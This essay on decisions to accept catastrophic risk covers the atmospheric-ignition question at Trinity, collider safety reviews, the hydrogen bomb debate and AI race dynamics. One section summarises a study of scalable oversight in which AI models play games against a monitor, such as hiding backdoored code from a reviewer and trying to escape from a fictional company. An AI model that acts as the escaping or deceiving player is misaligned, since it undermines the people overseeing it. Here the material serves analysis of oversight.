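Before the Manhattan Project's scientists built a bomb, they investigated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. A weapon test normally endangers only the people near it, but if this danger was real, the first test would have put everyone at risk. Whoever approved that test had to conclude either that there was no danger or that the remaining danger was acceptable.

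### Teller's question

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met at Berkeley to study a bomb in which a fission explosion would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the same heat would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If that energy made neighbouring nuclei react too, the reaction could spread around the world.

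Oppenheimer was alarmed and took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who later ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". He recalled this in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed with him. According to Ord, a runaway reaction had looked possible only because Teller's assumptions were so pessimistic.

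The reaction should die out because it loses energy faster than it produces it. Nuclei repel each other, so they react only in an extremely hot gas, where they move fast enough to overcome the repulsion. But the electrons in such a gas give off radiation whenever they pass close to a nucleus. Air is transparent to most of this radiation, so it escapes without heating the next layer. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region produces more energy than it radiates away.

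Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in LA-602, a Los Alamos report of August 1946. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so they deliberately overestimated the danger by assuming very high reaction rates. They still found that radiation losses "always overcompensate the gains", according to an abstract reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The ratio of losses to gains fell as the assumed temperature rose, reaching 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. Only a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres could have heated enough air to that temperature. Even then, electrons would have lost energy to light through another process, which Arthur Compton had discovered in the 1920s, and this would have stopped the reaction.

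The three physicists mentioned a "distant possibility" that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself. They called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) describes the report's ending as a doubt that the project disregarded at the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945. His chronology is wrong, because the report came thirteen months after the test. Konopinski had worked on the problem during the war, and the physicists at Trinity probably relied on similar reasoning, but the report doesn't show that anyone overruled a written warning.

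There is better evidence that some uncertainty remained. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risk of igniting the atmosphere had been greater at the first test, Trinity, than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had required longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was defending the hydrogen bomb, so this comparison helped his case. James Conant, who watched the test, recalled that the flash lasted so much longer than he expected that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. Bethe said this possibility never occurred to him at Trinity, where he was worried that a component he had helped design would fail.

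### Three in a million

Compton later recalled thinking it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Taken literally, this rules out accepting any such risk, however small. The well-known number comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him for *The American Weekly* in 1959.

Accounts of what Buck reported conflict. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton would let the project continue only if the calculated chance of disaster was below three in a million. According to Horgan, Compton approved the test after calculating odds "slightly less" than one in three million, which is about nine times smaller. The most likely explanation is that Compton's limit was three in a million, the calculated risk came out slightly below it, and someone later garbled the figure.

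Bethe rejected the story. He wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere, and that Compton had never seen the calculations. Bethe was not an ideal witness to what Compton told Buck, since he misdated the interview to the late 1940s. He had also been more guarded after the war, when, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

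But the physics supports Bethe on the number. The calculation compares energy lost with energy gained, so it produces a ratio, not a probability. To reach three in a million, the physicists would also have needed to estimate how likely they were to be wrong, and neither Bethe nor the 1946 report describes such an estimate. The figure is therefore poor evidence of what anyone calculated in 1942 or 1945. At best, it shows what risk Compton considered acceptable many years later.

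The difference between Bethe and Compton matters morally. If Bethe was right that the reaction was impossible, nobody had to accept any risk on humanity's behalf. But if Compton believed the chance was almost three in a million, he accepted an expected loss of nearly 7,000 lives, given a world population of about 2.3 billion. Physicists can judge whether air will burn, but their expertise doesn't help them decide whether a weapon is worth that risk.

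### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculated probability is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a standard formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety report normally provides only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. To calculate the total risk, a decision-maker also needs the chance that the argument is flawed, P(not A), and the chance of catastrophe if it is, P(X|not A).

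Suppose, using invented figures, that a laboratory calculates a 1 in a billion chance that an experiment will destroy the world. Its reviewers believe there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument behind the calculation has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if so. The possible flaw adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, so the total risk is about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the calculated figure. If the laboratory refined its calculation and got 1 in a trillion, the total would barely change. It would do better to look for flaws in the argument or find a second, independent argument.

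Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds: an inadequate theory, a model that leaves out something important, and a mistake in the calculations. They look at error rates in other fields. One study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. These rates are a poor guide to how often a team of physicists makes a serious mistake, but they are enough to make it implausible that the chance of error is as low as one in a billion.

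The chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. For example, a sign error in a calculation about whether nitrogen in the air could ignite does not mean that it could. A project's opponents can choose a high figure for this chance to make the total risk alarming, and its supporters can choose a low one.

Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do that, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster. This is a good reply, and it suggests that reviewers should set the figure according to whether anyone has identified a specific mechanism, as Teller had.

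Another objection is that an error could just as easily mean the true risk is lower than calculated. This is correct for a calculated risk of 40 percent. But when the calculated risk is 1 in a billion, the true risk can be only very slightly lower, while it could be much higher.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, codenamed Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of about 5 megatons and got 15. They had counted on energy from the lithium-6 in the fuel and treated the lithium-7 as inert, but the lithium-7 contributed more energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, where it killed one of the crew. *Experiment in Annihilation*, an early account, puts the expected yield at 4 to 6 megatons and the actual yield at about 14.

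Ord uses this test to question the ignition calculation. He would want the chance of a major error to be below 1 percent before anyone risked igniting the atmosphere, and he doubts that Los Alamos could meet that standard. Its scientists made a major error in 1954, even though by then they knew more about such reactions and had spent longer on the problem.

The comparison is imperfect because the Bravo team was trying to predict the actual yield, whereas Konopinski and his colleagues exaggerated the danger to see whether ignition was possible even then. Their method works even if the assumed reaction rates are wrong, as long as they aren't too low, but it fails if everyone has overlooked an important reaction, as happened with lithium-7. The three physicists had admitted that they could not entirely exclude another way for the air to burn. Castle Bravo is good evidence that experts can make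 this kind of mistake even when they know lives are at stake, although one case doesn't establish how often they do.

Wartime secrecy prevented any outside check on the ignition work, and the physicists had a strong interest in a result that let them continue. Ord suggests that the project could have asked one group to make the best possible case for stopping and a second group of physicists to analyse the problem from scratch, all without breaking secrecy.

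### The collider reviews

Particle physicists later faced the same question in public. Critics feared that a new collider might create a black hole, produce a form of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into the same material, or push empty space into a more stable state, which would destroy everything. The usual answer was that the Moon has survived billions of years of more energetic collisions caused by cosmic rays.

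Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000, the laboratory commissioned a safety review by physicists from other institutions. A separate published analysis put the risk from strange matter at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation, and this became a key part of the safety case. Ord and colleagues count about thirty steps in the analysis's argument. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance that the argument is flawed, which is more than a million times the estimated annual risk.

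Other scientists could check the argument because it was public. In 2004 Adrian Kent pointed out misstated probabilities in some versions. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a more serious problem. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if such disasters were common, everyone alive to consider the question would be on a planet that had escaped them. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect and put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year. By then the collider had been running for five years with a faulty safety argument, but the flaw turned out not to matter because the corrected estimate was lower than the original.

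In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano analysed whether black holes created by the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, could endanger the Earth. They gave several arguments, all of which would have to fail before there was any danger. The black holes should evaporate immediately. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, in which case the Earth would already have trapped similar ones created by cosmic rays and survived. If stable, neutral black holes could form, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

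According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published a probability for a black-hole disaster at CERN, but Mangano mentioned odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a figure, so almost all of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

Ord and colleagues thought that even the published analysis was not enough. For illustration, they assumed a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw in the argument. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 percent, and they saw no substantive argument that the chance was that low. A physicist could reply that the three lines of defence were such an argument. Outsiders could at least read and criticise the analysis, although many of its reviewers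 belonged to a profession that wanted the colliders built.

### A "Compton constant" for AI

Tegmark has since proposed that AI developers make a similar calculation. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that a superintelligent AI would escape human control. The paper calls the story about Compton apocryphal and gives his figure as 3 in 100,000, ten times the limit in the Nautilus version.

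Their model treats oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a stronger Houdini, which tries to defeat it. They had AI models play four such games. In one, Houdini hides malicious code in a program and the Guard looks for it. They used Elo ratings, as in chess, to measure how performance in each role changed with a model's general ability. A player whose rating in a game is 400 points above its opponent's has ten-to-one odds of winning.

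The next step is a chain of supervision. A trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of a stronger one still. Control requires every check to succeed, so the model multiplies their probabilities. Three checks that each work 90 percent of the time, for example, succeed together only 73 percent of the time. The researchers then calculated the best number of steps for an AI rated 400 points above its first supervisor in general ability:

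| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate: a judge decides which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia: players try to identify a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code: a reviewer looks for malicious code | 10.0% |
| Wargames: a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Even the Debate result is not encouraging, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. But subtracting these percentages from 100 would not give a real Compton constant. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the games are simplified and that the models deceived only because the researchers told them to. They present their method as a way to estimate the constant from future, more realistic tests.

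The wargame is still far from a realistic test of escape, because a model could play it very well without knowing how to break out of a real company's network. One model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates events and decides who won. The same invented scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, appears in 12 percent of the transcripts.

More fundamentally, no agreed theory connects these scores with an actual loss of control. Physicists in 1942 understood electrical repulsion and radiation well, even though they lacked measurements for nitrogen. AI researchers have no comparable account of when a system would try to escape or what would stop it. In the formula, A would have to include the claim that real oversight works like these games. The chance that that claim is false is much higher than 1 in 1,000 and may well be above half. The answer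 would then depend mainly on the risk if the model is wrong, which the model cannot estimate.

Experts disagree about the probability of losing control of AI. Engels and colleagues note that Yann LeCun considers it negligible, Dario Amodei has put it at 10 to 20 percent, and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate is high enough to make loss of control the expected outcome. Bethe's calculation quickly settled a disagreement among physicists because they accepted the same theory, but no calculation could yet settle the one between LeCun and Hinton.

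*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using estimates even when they are uncertain. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to rely on, and risk managers often have to work with rough and disputed expert judgements. When doing nothing is also a choice, there is no alternative to using such estimates. This is a good reason to ask developers for their estimates, with ranges and reasons, but it doesn't justify calling the result a constant, which suggests the precision of physics. A range may be enough to make the decision. A developer who cannot rule out a 10 percent chance of losing control can decide to stop without finding out whether the true figure is 20 percent. The capability thresholds in companies' safety frameworks limit what a model can do but don't set an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

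Any such limit must also account for repetition. If the risk of losing control is 1 percent every month, the chance of keeping it falls below half in under six years. Häggström similarly argues that if each new model carried a 2 percent risk of extinction, humanity would probably not survive 35 releases. Both calculations assume that the risks are independent, which they may not be, because several safe releases would be some evidence that the next similar one is safe too. But a company that approves each release separately can still accumulate a total risk that nobody agreed to.

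### Who may accept the risk

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse. Unlike the driver, AI companies have asked almost none of the people they might endanger whether they accept the risk.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would not halt AI development over an extinction risk below 2 percent, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter", because advanced AI might save humanity from other dangers. That limit is coherent as a choice for himself, but applying it to 8 billion people means accepting 160 million deaths on average, many of them among people who would have chosen a much lower limit.

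Individual consent cannot solve this problem. In medicine, informed consent lets each patient refuse, but if everyone on Earth had the same right over technology, one person could block any project that affected the whole world. Häggström therefore argues for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. This would be much better than letting one company decide, but American voters have no authority to accept a risk for Indonesians, and future generations cannot vote. Ord raises the same difficulty about the atomic bomb, suggesting that it was arguably not for a single nation, let alone a few scientists, to decide whether the checks had been thorough enough.

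Nobody needs permission to take a sufficiently small risk. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global disaster. For larger risks, no existing institution can consent on behalf of everyone, so a decision-maker who goes ahead risks other people's lives without their consent. The decision-maker owes them at least a public argument that others can challenge, a comparison with not going ahead, and a share of the benefit. The collider laboratories made their argument public, but Compton did not. In Bethe's account, Oppenheimer took the question to Compton and it went no higher.

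Referring the question to a higher authority would not necessarily have helped. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not tell him for certain whether a nuclear chain reaction would stay under control. According to Speer, Hitler was not pleased by the idea of the Earth turning into a glowing star, but he also joked about it and said he wouldn't live to see it.

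The German programme also limited what American restraint could achieve. If Teller had been right that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, a German test would have been as deadly as an American one, and cancelling Trinity would not have prevented it. But Germany would have had the same reason to stop, so the safest response to a sound proof of the danger would have been to share it with the Germans.

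## The argument that a rival will deploy it anyway

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany, and many of its scientists joined because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. Governments and companies have since used the same argument to defend other dangerous technologies, saying that deployment is risky but that a rival will otherwise do it first. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, writes that someone is racing if they do something that would be bad, given its effects on other people, and justify it on the grounds that the world is better off if they win.

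Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. A rival is able to deploy the technology and is trying to.
2. Our restraint would not stop the rival or slow it down.
3. It would be worse for the rival to be first than for us to deploy.
4. Our deploying would not make the rival go faster.
5. A review would cost us decisive time.

Only the claim about time is a reason to skip the review, and the other claims are reasons to deploy. Evidence for one premise may be irrelevant to the next. For example, spies may discover that a rival is building a weapon, but that doesn't show whether the rival would stop if someone proposed a deal.

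### The race with Germany

In 1939 it was reasonable to fear a German bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission months earlier, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. But in 1942 the German authorities decided against an all-out effort, and the Americans, who didn't know this, kept racing for more than two years. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, an Allied intelligence unit that followed the advancing armies, found papers in Strasbourg indicating that the Germans were far from building a bomb.

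The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat went to Los Alamos to help build a deterrent against Hitler. He described his time there in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), which the Nuclear Museum excerpts as *Rotblat Account*. At a dinner in March 1944, he heard Groves say that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then losing thousands of soldiers a day fighting Germany. Rotblat admitted he might not have remembered the exact words. When he learned late that year that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

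Security officers had a thick file accusing Joseph Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He refuted it easily because the dates were wrong, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving the Manhattan Project, so his colleagues never had to respond to his reason.

Rotblat gathered from other conversations why scientists who had also joined because of Germany chose to stay. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work, which they wanted to see before debating its use. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. Byers (2002) reports in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* that Richard Feynman later told the BBC he had been so busy he forgot to think about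 why he had joined.

In his record of a conversation on 27 March 1945, Groves wrote that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture" but not the necessity of going ahead. He had just warned that holding back from using the bomb would ruin the reputation of everyone who had authorised the work. By then, much of the pressure to continue came from the money and reputations already invested, where it had once come from fear of Germany.

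That fear had never justified the use officials were planning. In May 1943, as Byers recounts, the committee overseeing the project favoured dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet, partly because the Japanese would learn less from a dud than the Germans would. Japan was not a serious competitor in the race to build a bomb. A defender of the project could say that the Strasbourg papers were incomplete and that continuing until Germany surrendered was prudent. This is a good reason to have kept working until May 1945, but using the bomb in August needed a different justification.

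The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield compares this case with the "missile gap" in *Are you really in a race?* (2022). In the late 1950s, American analysts believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but in 1961 it turned out to have about four. In both cases, clever and well-meaning people sped up an arms race because they wrongly believed they were losing it. Belfield chose cases where the belief was wrong, so they can't show how often such beliefs are wrong, but they do show that sincere experts can be mistaken about losing a race.

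Saunders recommends that anyone who enters a race write down beforehand what would make them stop, such as a large enough lead, and keep checking whether the rival is really close. Nobody at Los Alamos had such a list. If they had, they would have had to decide whether to continue when the news from Germany arrived.

### What the advisers said about the hydrogen bomb

On 23 September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission ran the American nuclear programme, and Lewis Strauss, one of its five members, proposed developing a hydrogen bomb in response. The commission asked its scientific advisers whether to start an all-out effort to build one.

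The decision was whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, not whether to use it. But a deterrent works by being available, so building one already achieves much of what its builders intended. The question was also broader than any that officials had put to the committees of 1945. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975) reports that the commissioners asked whether the nation would use such a weapon at all, and what it would add to the atomic bomb.

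Eight members of the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October. They included Conant and Fermi, who had both advised on Hiroshima. They thought that an imaginative, concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, although only a full test could prove that a design worked. Once a design worked, there would be no natural limit to the bomb's power, because designers could keep adding cheap deuterium. The members expected that a bomb small enough for an aircraft to carry would be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb.

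None of them supported the all-out effort. They objected to a bomb so large that it could not be used without killing vast numbers of civilians, not to nuclear weapons as such. They also recommended producing more fissile material and more atomic weapons for the battlefield, and even supported research on "boosters", which use a little fusion fuel to make an ordinary atomic bomb more efficient.

The members disagreed about how firmly to renounce the hydrogen bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment never to build it. They also answered the argument that the Soviets might build one anyway. An American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviets from doing so, they said, and if the Soviets used theirs, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They therefore did not expect a disaster even if American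 restraint failed to influence Moscow.

Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi used stronger moral language, calling the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but made a more conditional proposal. They wanted the president to declare it wrong to start developing the weapon and to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. They thought the United States would probably detect a foreign test even without inspectors. Their plan was harder to dismiss as naive because it offered the Soviets an agreement and gave the Americans a way to detect violations.

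On 9 November the commissioners sent Truman the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). They agreed that the Soviets could probably develop the weapon about as quickly as the United States, and that two competing programmes would intensify the arms race. They also agreed that by 1956 the Super might not add much to the area that American bombs could destroy. America might even be more vulnerable than Russia to the largest bombs, which an enemy could deliver by ship.

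They still split three to two. Chairman David Lilienthal and two others opposed development. One of the two, the physicist Henry Smyth, pointed out that the government could reverse a decision not to build more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control, and to build the weapon if that failed. All five believed that the Soviets could build it too, so they disagreed about what restraint would achieve and how much being second would matter.

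### The case for building it

Dean thought that renouncing the hydrogen bomb would give the Soviet Union "a potential monopoly" and shake the confidence of America's allies in Western Europe. Allies who believed, even mistakenly, that atomic bombs could no longer protect them might make concessions to Moscow, so his argument didn't require the hydrogen bomb to be militarily necessary. This was the best answer to the committee's confidence in the atomic stockpile, because deterrence depends on what governments believe.

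In numbered premises, Strauss's *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) argued that the weapon was probably feasible, that the Soviets were technically capable of building it, and that they might have started years earlier. Strauss added that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds. This was a poor reason, since religion had not kept the American government from bombing Hiroshima. His better reasons were that the Kremlin probably wouldn't believe an announcement of American restraint, and that if the United States made the promise and later broke it, the Soviets might interpret the reversal as preparation for war. Smyth had treated a decision to wait as easy to undo, without considering that undoing it in a crisis could be dangerous.

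Strauss also reported new studies of radioactive pollution. One of the main technical claims against the weapon had been the commission's warning that about ten of the bombs might pollute the atmosphere to a dangerous extent. Two months of deliberation corrected that claim, as the new studies raised the number to many hundreds.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb. They argued that military considerations "decisively" outweighed possible social, psychological and moral objections, and that American restraint would not stop others from developing the weapon. They didn't explain why retaliation with atomic bombs would be inadequate.

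Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, thought opponents of the hydrogen bomb were inconsistent. In a long letter, *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to President Truman*, he saw no moral difference between one huge explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage. He was right that they should explain why destroying the same area with atomic bombs would be acceptable. But this also weakens his own case, because if many small bombs can do the same damage, the country that already has them has less need of a large one.

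### Truman's decision

Truman referred the question to Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. On 31 January 1950 they brought him their recommendation in a meeting that lasted a few minutes. According to Gordon Arneson, a State Department official who worked on the decision, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it. They said yes, and he replied that in that case he had no choice.

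If Arneson's account is right, Truman treated the premise that the Russians could build the bomb as if it were the whole argument, although the commissioners who voted against the bomb had thought so too. Truman might have considered the other premises in the preceding weeks, when he had all of the main papers, but the final meeting was short and left little opportunity to challenge them. He also had not tried the secret approach to Moscow that even Dean and Strauss had originally proposed.

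In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) announced that, on his orders, the Atomic Energy Commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", and he counted the hydrogen bomb among them. The work would go on until a satisfactory plan for international control was reached. By describing his decision as a continuation, he made the choice between a small research effort and a major programme sound routine.

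Truman's advisers had asked whether a programme to test the feasibility of a thermonuclear weapon would prejudge more fundamental decisions, including whether to stockpile the weapon if it worked. This is recorded in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a review of American strategy that Truman ordered on the same day as his directive. But in a letter of 31 January, Truman also ordered work on delivering the bomb to begin at the same time as the feasibility programme, as Foster later recalled in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*. With bombers and bomb casings already in preparation, a successful test would make it much harder to decide against a stockpile.

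### Would restraint have worked?

The two countries then tested a series of large bombs:

| Date | Country | Test |
|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | Mike, the first true hydrogen bomb device, 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | United States | King, a pure fission bomb, 0.5 megatons |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | Joe 4, partly powered by fusion, a few tenths of a megaton |
| March 1954 | United States | Castle Bravo, a more practical hydrogen bomb, 15 megatons |
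| November 1955 | Soviet Union | First true Soviet hydrogen bomb, a few megatons |

The physicist Herbert York, who had directed the hydrogen bomb laboratory at Livermore, used this chronology to argue that the United States could safely have followed the committee's advice even if the Soviets had ignored American restraint. In his scenario, the Soviet Joe 4 test in August 1953 would have alerted the Americans, who would already have had a pure fission bomb of similar size. They would then have started a crash programme, with faster computers and better data than in 1950, and tested their own hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956.

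In York's worst plausible case, the Soviets would still have tested their superbomb in November 1955, perhaps a few months before the United States tested its own. He thinks this wouldn't have mattered, because producing and deploying a large number of weapons takes years after the first test, and the United States had the greater production capacity. He considers it more likely that the Soviet test would have come in 1957 or 1958, because without the American Mike test the Soviets would not have known that a much more powerful design was possible and would have had no fallout from it to analyse.

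The delay might have given the two countries time to agree on a ban. York thinks the chance of this was well below even but worth a small risk. This is a sound way to argue for restraint, since the benefit would have been enormous and, on his account, failure would have done only modest harm.

The evidence that the Soviets would have built a hydrogen bomb despite American restraint is stronger than the evidence that they would have built it just as quickly. A group under the physicist Igor Tamm had been studying a hydrogen bomb since June 1948, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. Andrei Sakharov, a member of the group who later made the key contribution to the 1955 bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, would have taken American restraint for either a trick or a sign of weakness. Sakharov became a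 dissident and had no reason to flatter the two men, but he had not taken part in their discussions.

He also casts doubt on the value of Mike's fallout. He recalls collecting fresh snow to look for traces of the explosion, but a chemist poured the concentrated sample down the drain. The explosion itself could still have encouraged Soviet physicists to look for a better design. On 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's statement, the Soviet government ordered full-scale work on its own bomb. The timing suggests that the American announcement hastened the Soviet programme, but the order could also have been the natural next step after the atomic test of 1949.

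York wrote with the benefit of hindsight. In 1949 nobody in Washington knew that the Soviets would need six years, and Strauss feared that they might be nearly finished. But the committee had already made York's central point, that the atomic stockpile made coming second survivable. The people who wanted the bomb were right about Soviet intentions but probably overestimated the danger of a short Soviet lead. That was reason enough to try the secret approach first, as even two supporters of the bomb had proposed. In 1969 the United States renounced all biological weapons without waiting for a Soviet promise.

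### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI won't cause a disaster if the team wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.

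A team receives 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* = 0, but considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Take two teams that know each other's ability, with the leader ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*. That level is also the payoff it can expect, because it is the chance that its victory will be safe. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. So it will cut its precautions and overtake whenever:

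*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently *s* > *d*/*e*

The leader therefore sets its safety at *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If it falls to 0.2, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

In the model, the more strongly each team believes that its rival must not be first, the more dangerous the winner's AI will be, whichever team wins. Supporters of that premise tend to ignore this danger. The model also undermines the claim that going faster has no effect on the rival, since each team's cuts to safety put pressure on the other to cut as well.

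Less obviously, information can increase the danger. Suppose two teams draw their abilities at random between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1. If both abilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third, so the chance of disaster is about 67 percent. If nobody knows either ability, both teams choose the same safety level, *s*. Raising *s* slightly helps a team only when it wins, which is half the time, but it lowers the team's chance of winning by the amount of the increase, and a win is worth *s*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

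This seems to contradict Saunders' advice to keep track of rivals, but he was also concerned with races that don't exist, while the model assumes that every team knows it has a competitor. Better intelligence in 1942 would have shown the Americans that they hardly had one, which is different from learning that a real competitor is just behind.

The model is also built on the assumptions that the first team wins everything, precautions always slow a team down, a disaster is equally bad for everyone, and the teams cannot make a deal. The Soviet Union came second in the race for the hydrogen bomb and still got one, so not every race is winner-takes-all. Precautions may also pay for themselves if customers prefer a reliable product. The percentages are therefore not forecasts about real companies, but the reasoning explains how people who all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely.

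### How much time a review costs

In 1949–50, three months passed between the meeting of the Atomic Energy Commission's advisers and Truman's announcement that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. The commission expected development to take at least three years, and theoretical work continued during the debate, so a review of that length was unlikely to affect which country built the bomb first.

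An AI company's lead over its rivals can be smaller. Suppose a company is 12 weeks ahead of its nearest rival and a review takes 8 weeks. If 5 of those weeks overlap with testing the company would do anyway, the review delays the release by 3 weeks and leaves the company 9 weeks ahead. If its lead were only 2 weeks, the same review would put it a week behind.

A company rarely knows its lead so precisely, so it should compare risks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that its model has a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe without a review and 1 percent with one. The rival's model has a 10 percent chance. The rival has a 10 percent chance of finishing first, which the delay would raise to 15 percent. If only the first model matters, the total risk is:

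- without the review: 0.90 × 3% + 0.10 × 10% = 3.7%
- with the review: 0.85 × 1% + 0.15 × 10% = 2.35%

The review is worth the delay unless it raises the rival's chance of winning above 30 percent. If the rival's model is no more dangerous than the company's own unreviewed one, the review reduces the risk however long it takes, as long as the company still has some chance of finishing first. So a company that wants to justify skipping a review on safety grounds needs to show that the delay would be decisive and that the rival's model is considerably more dangerous than its own.

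### Competitor clauses and the dispute over slowing down

In its founding charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping a careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building human-level AI first. Saunders considers the promise mostly unrealistic. Later rules at AI companies instead allow a company to relax its own precautions in response to a competitor's conduct.

Under the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, it would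 now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

The best argument for such clauses is that a company that stops alone may only remove itself from the race. Its customers and researchers move to less careful firms, and it loses the chance to study the most advanced models or show that safeguards are practical. A company that promised to stop regardless of what rivals did would probably also face strong pressure to break the promise when it mattered.

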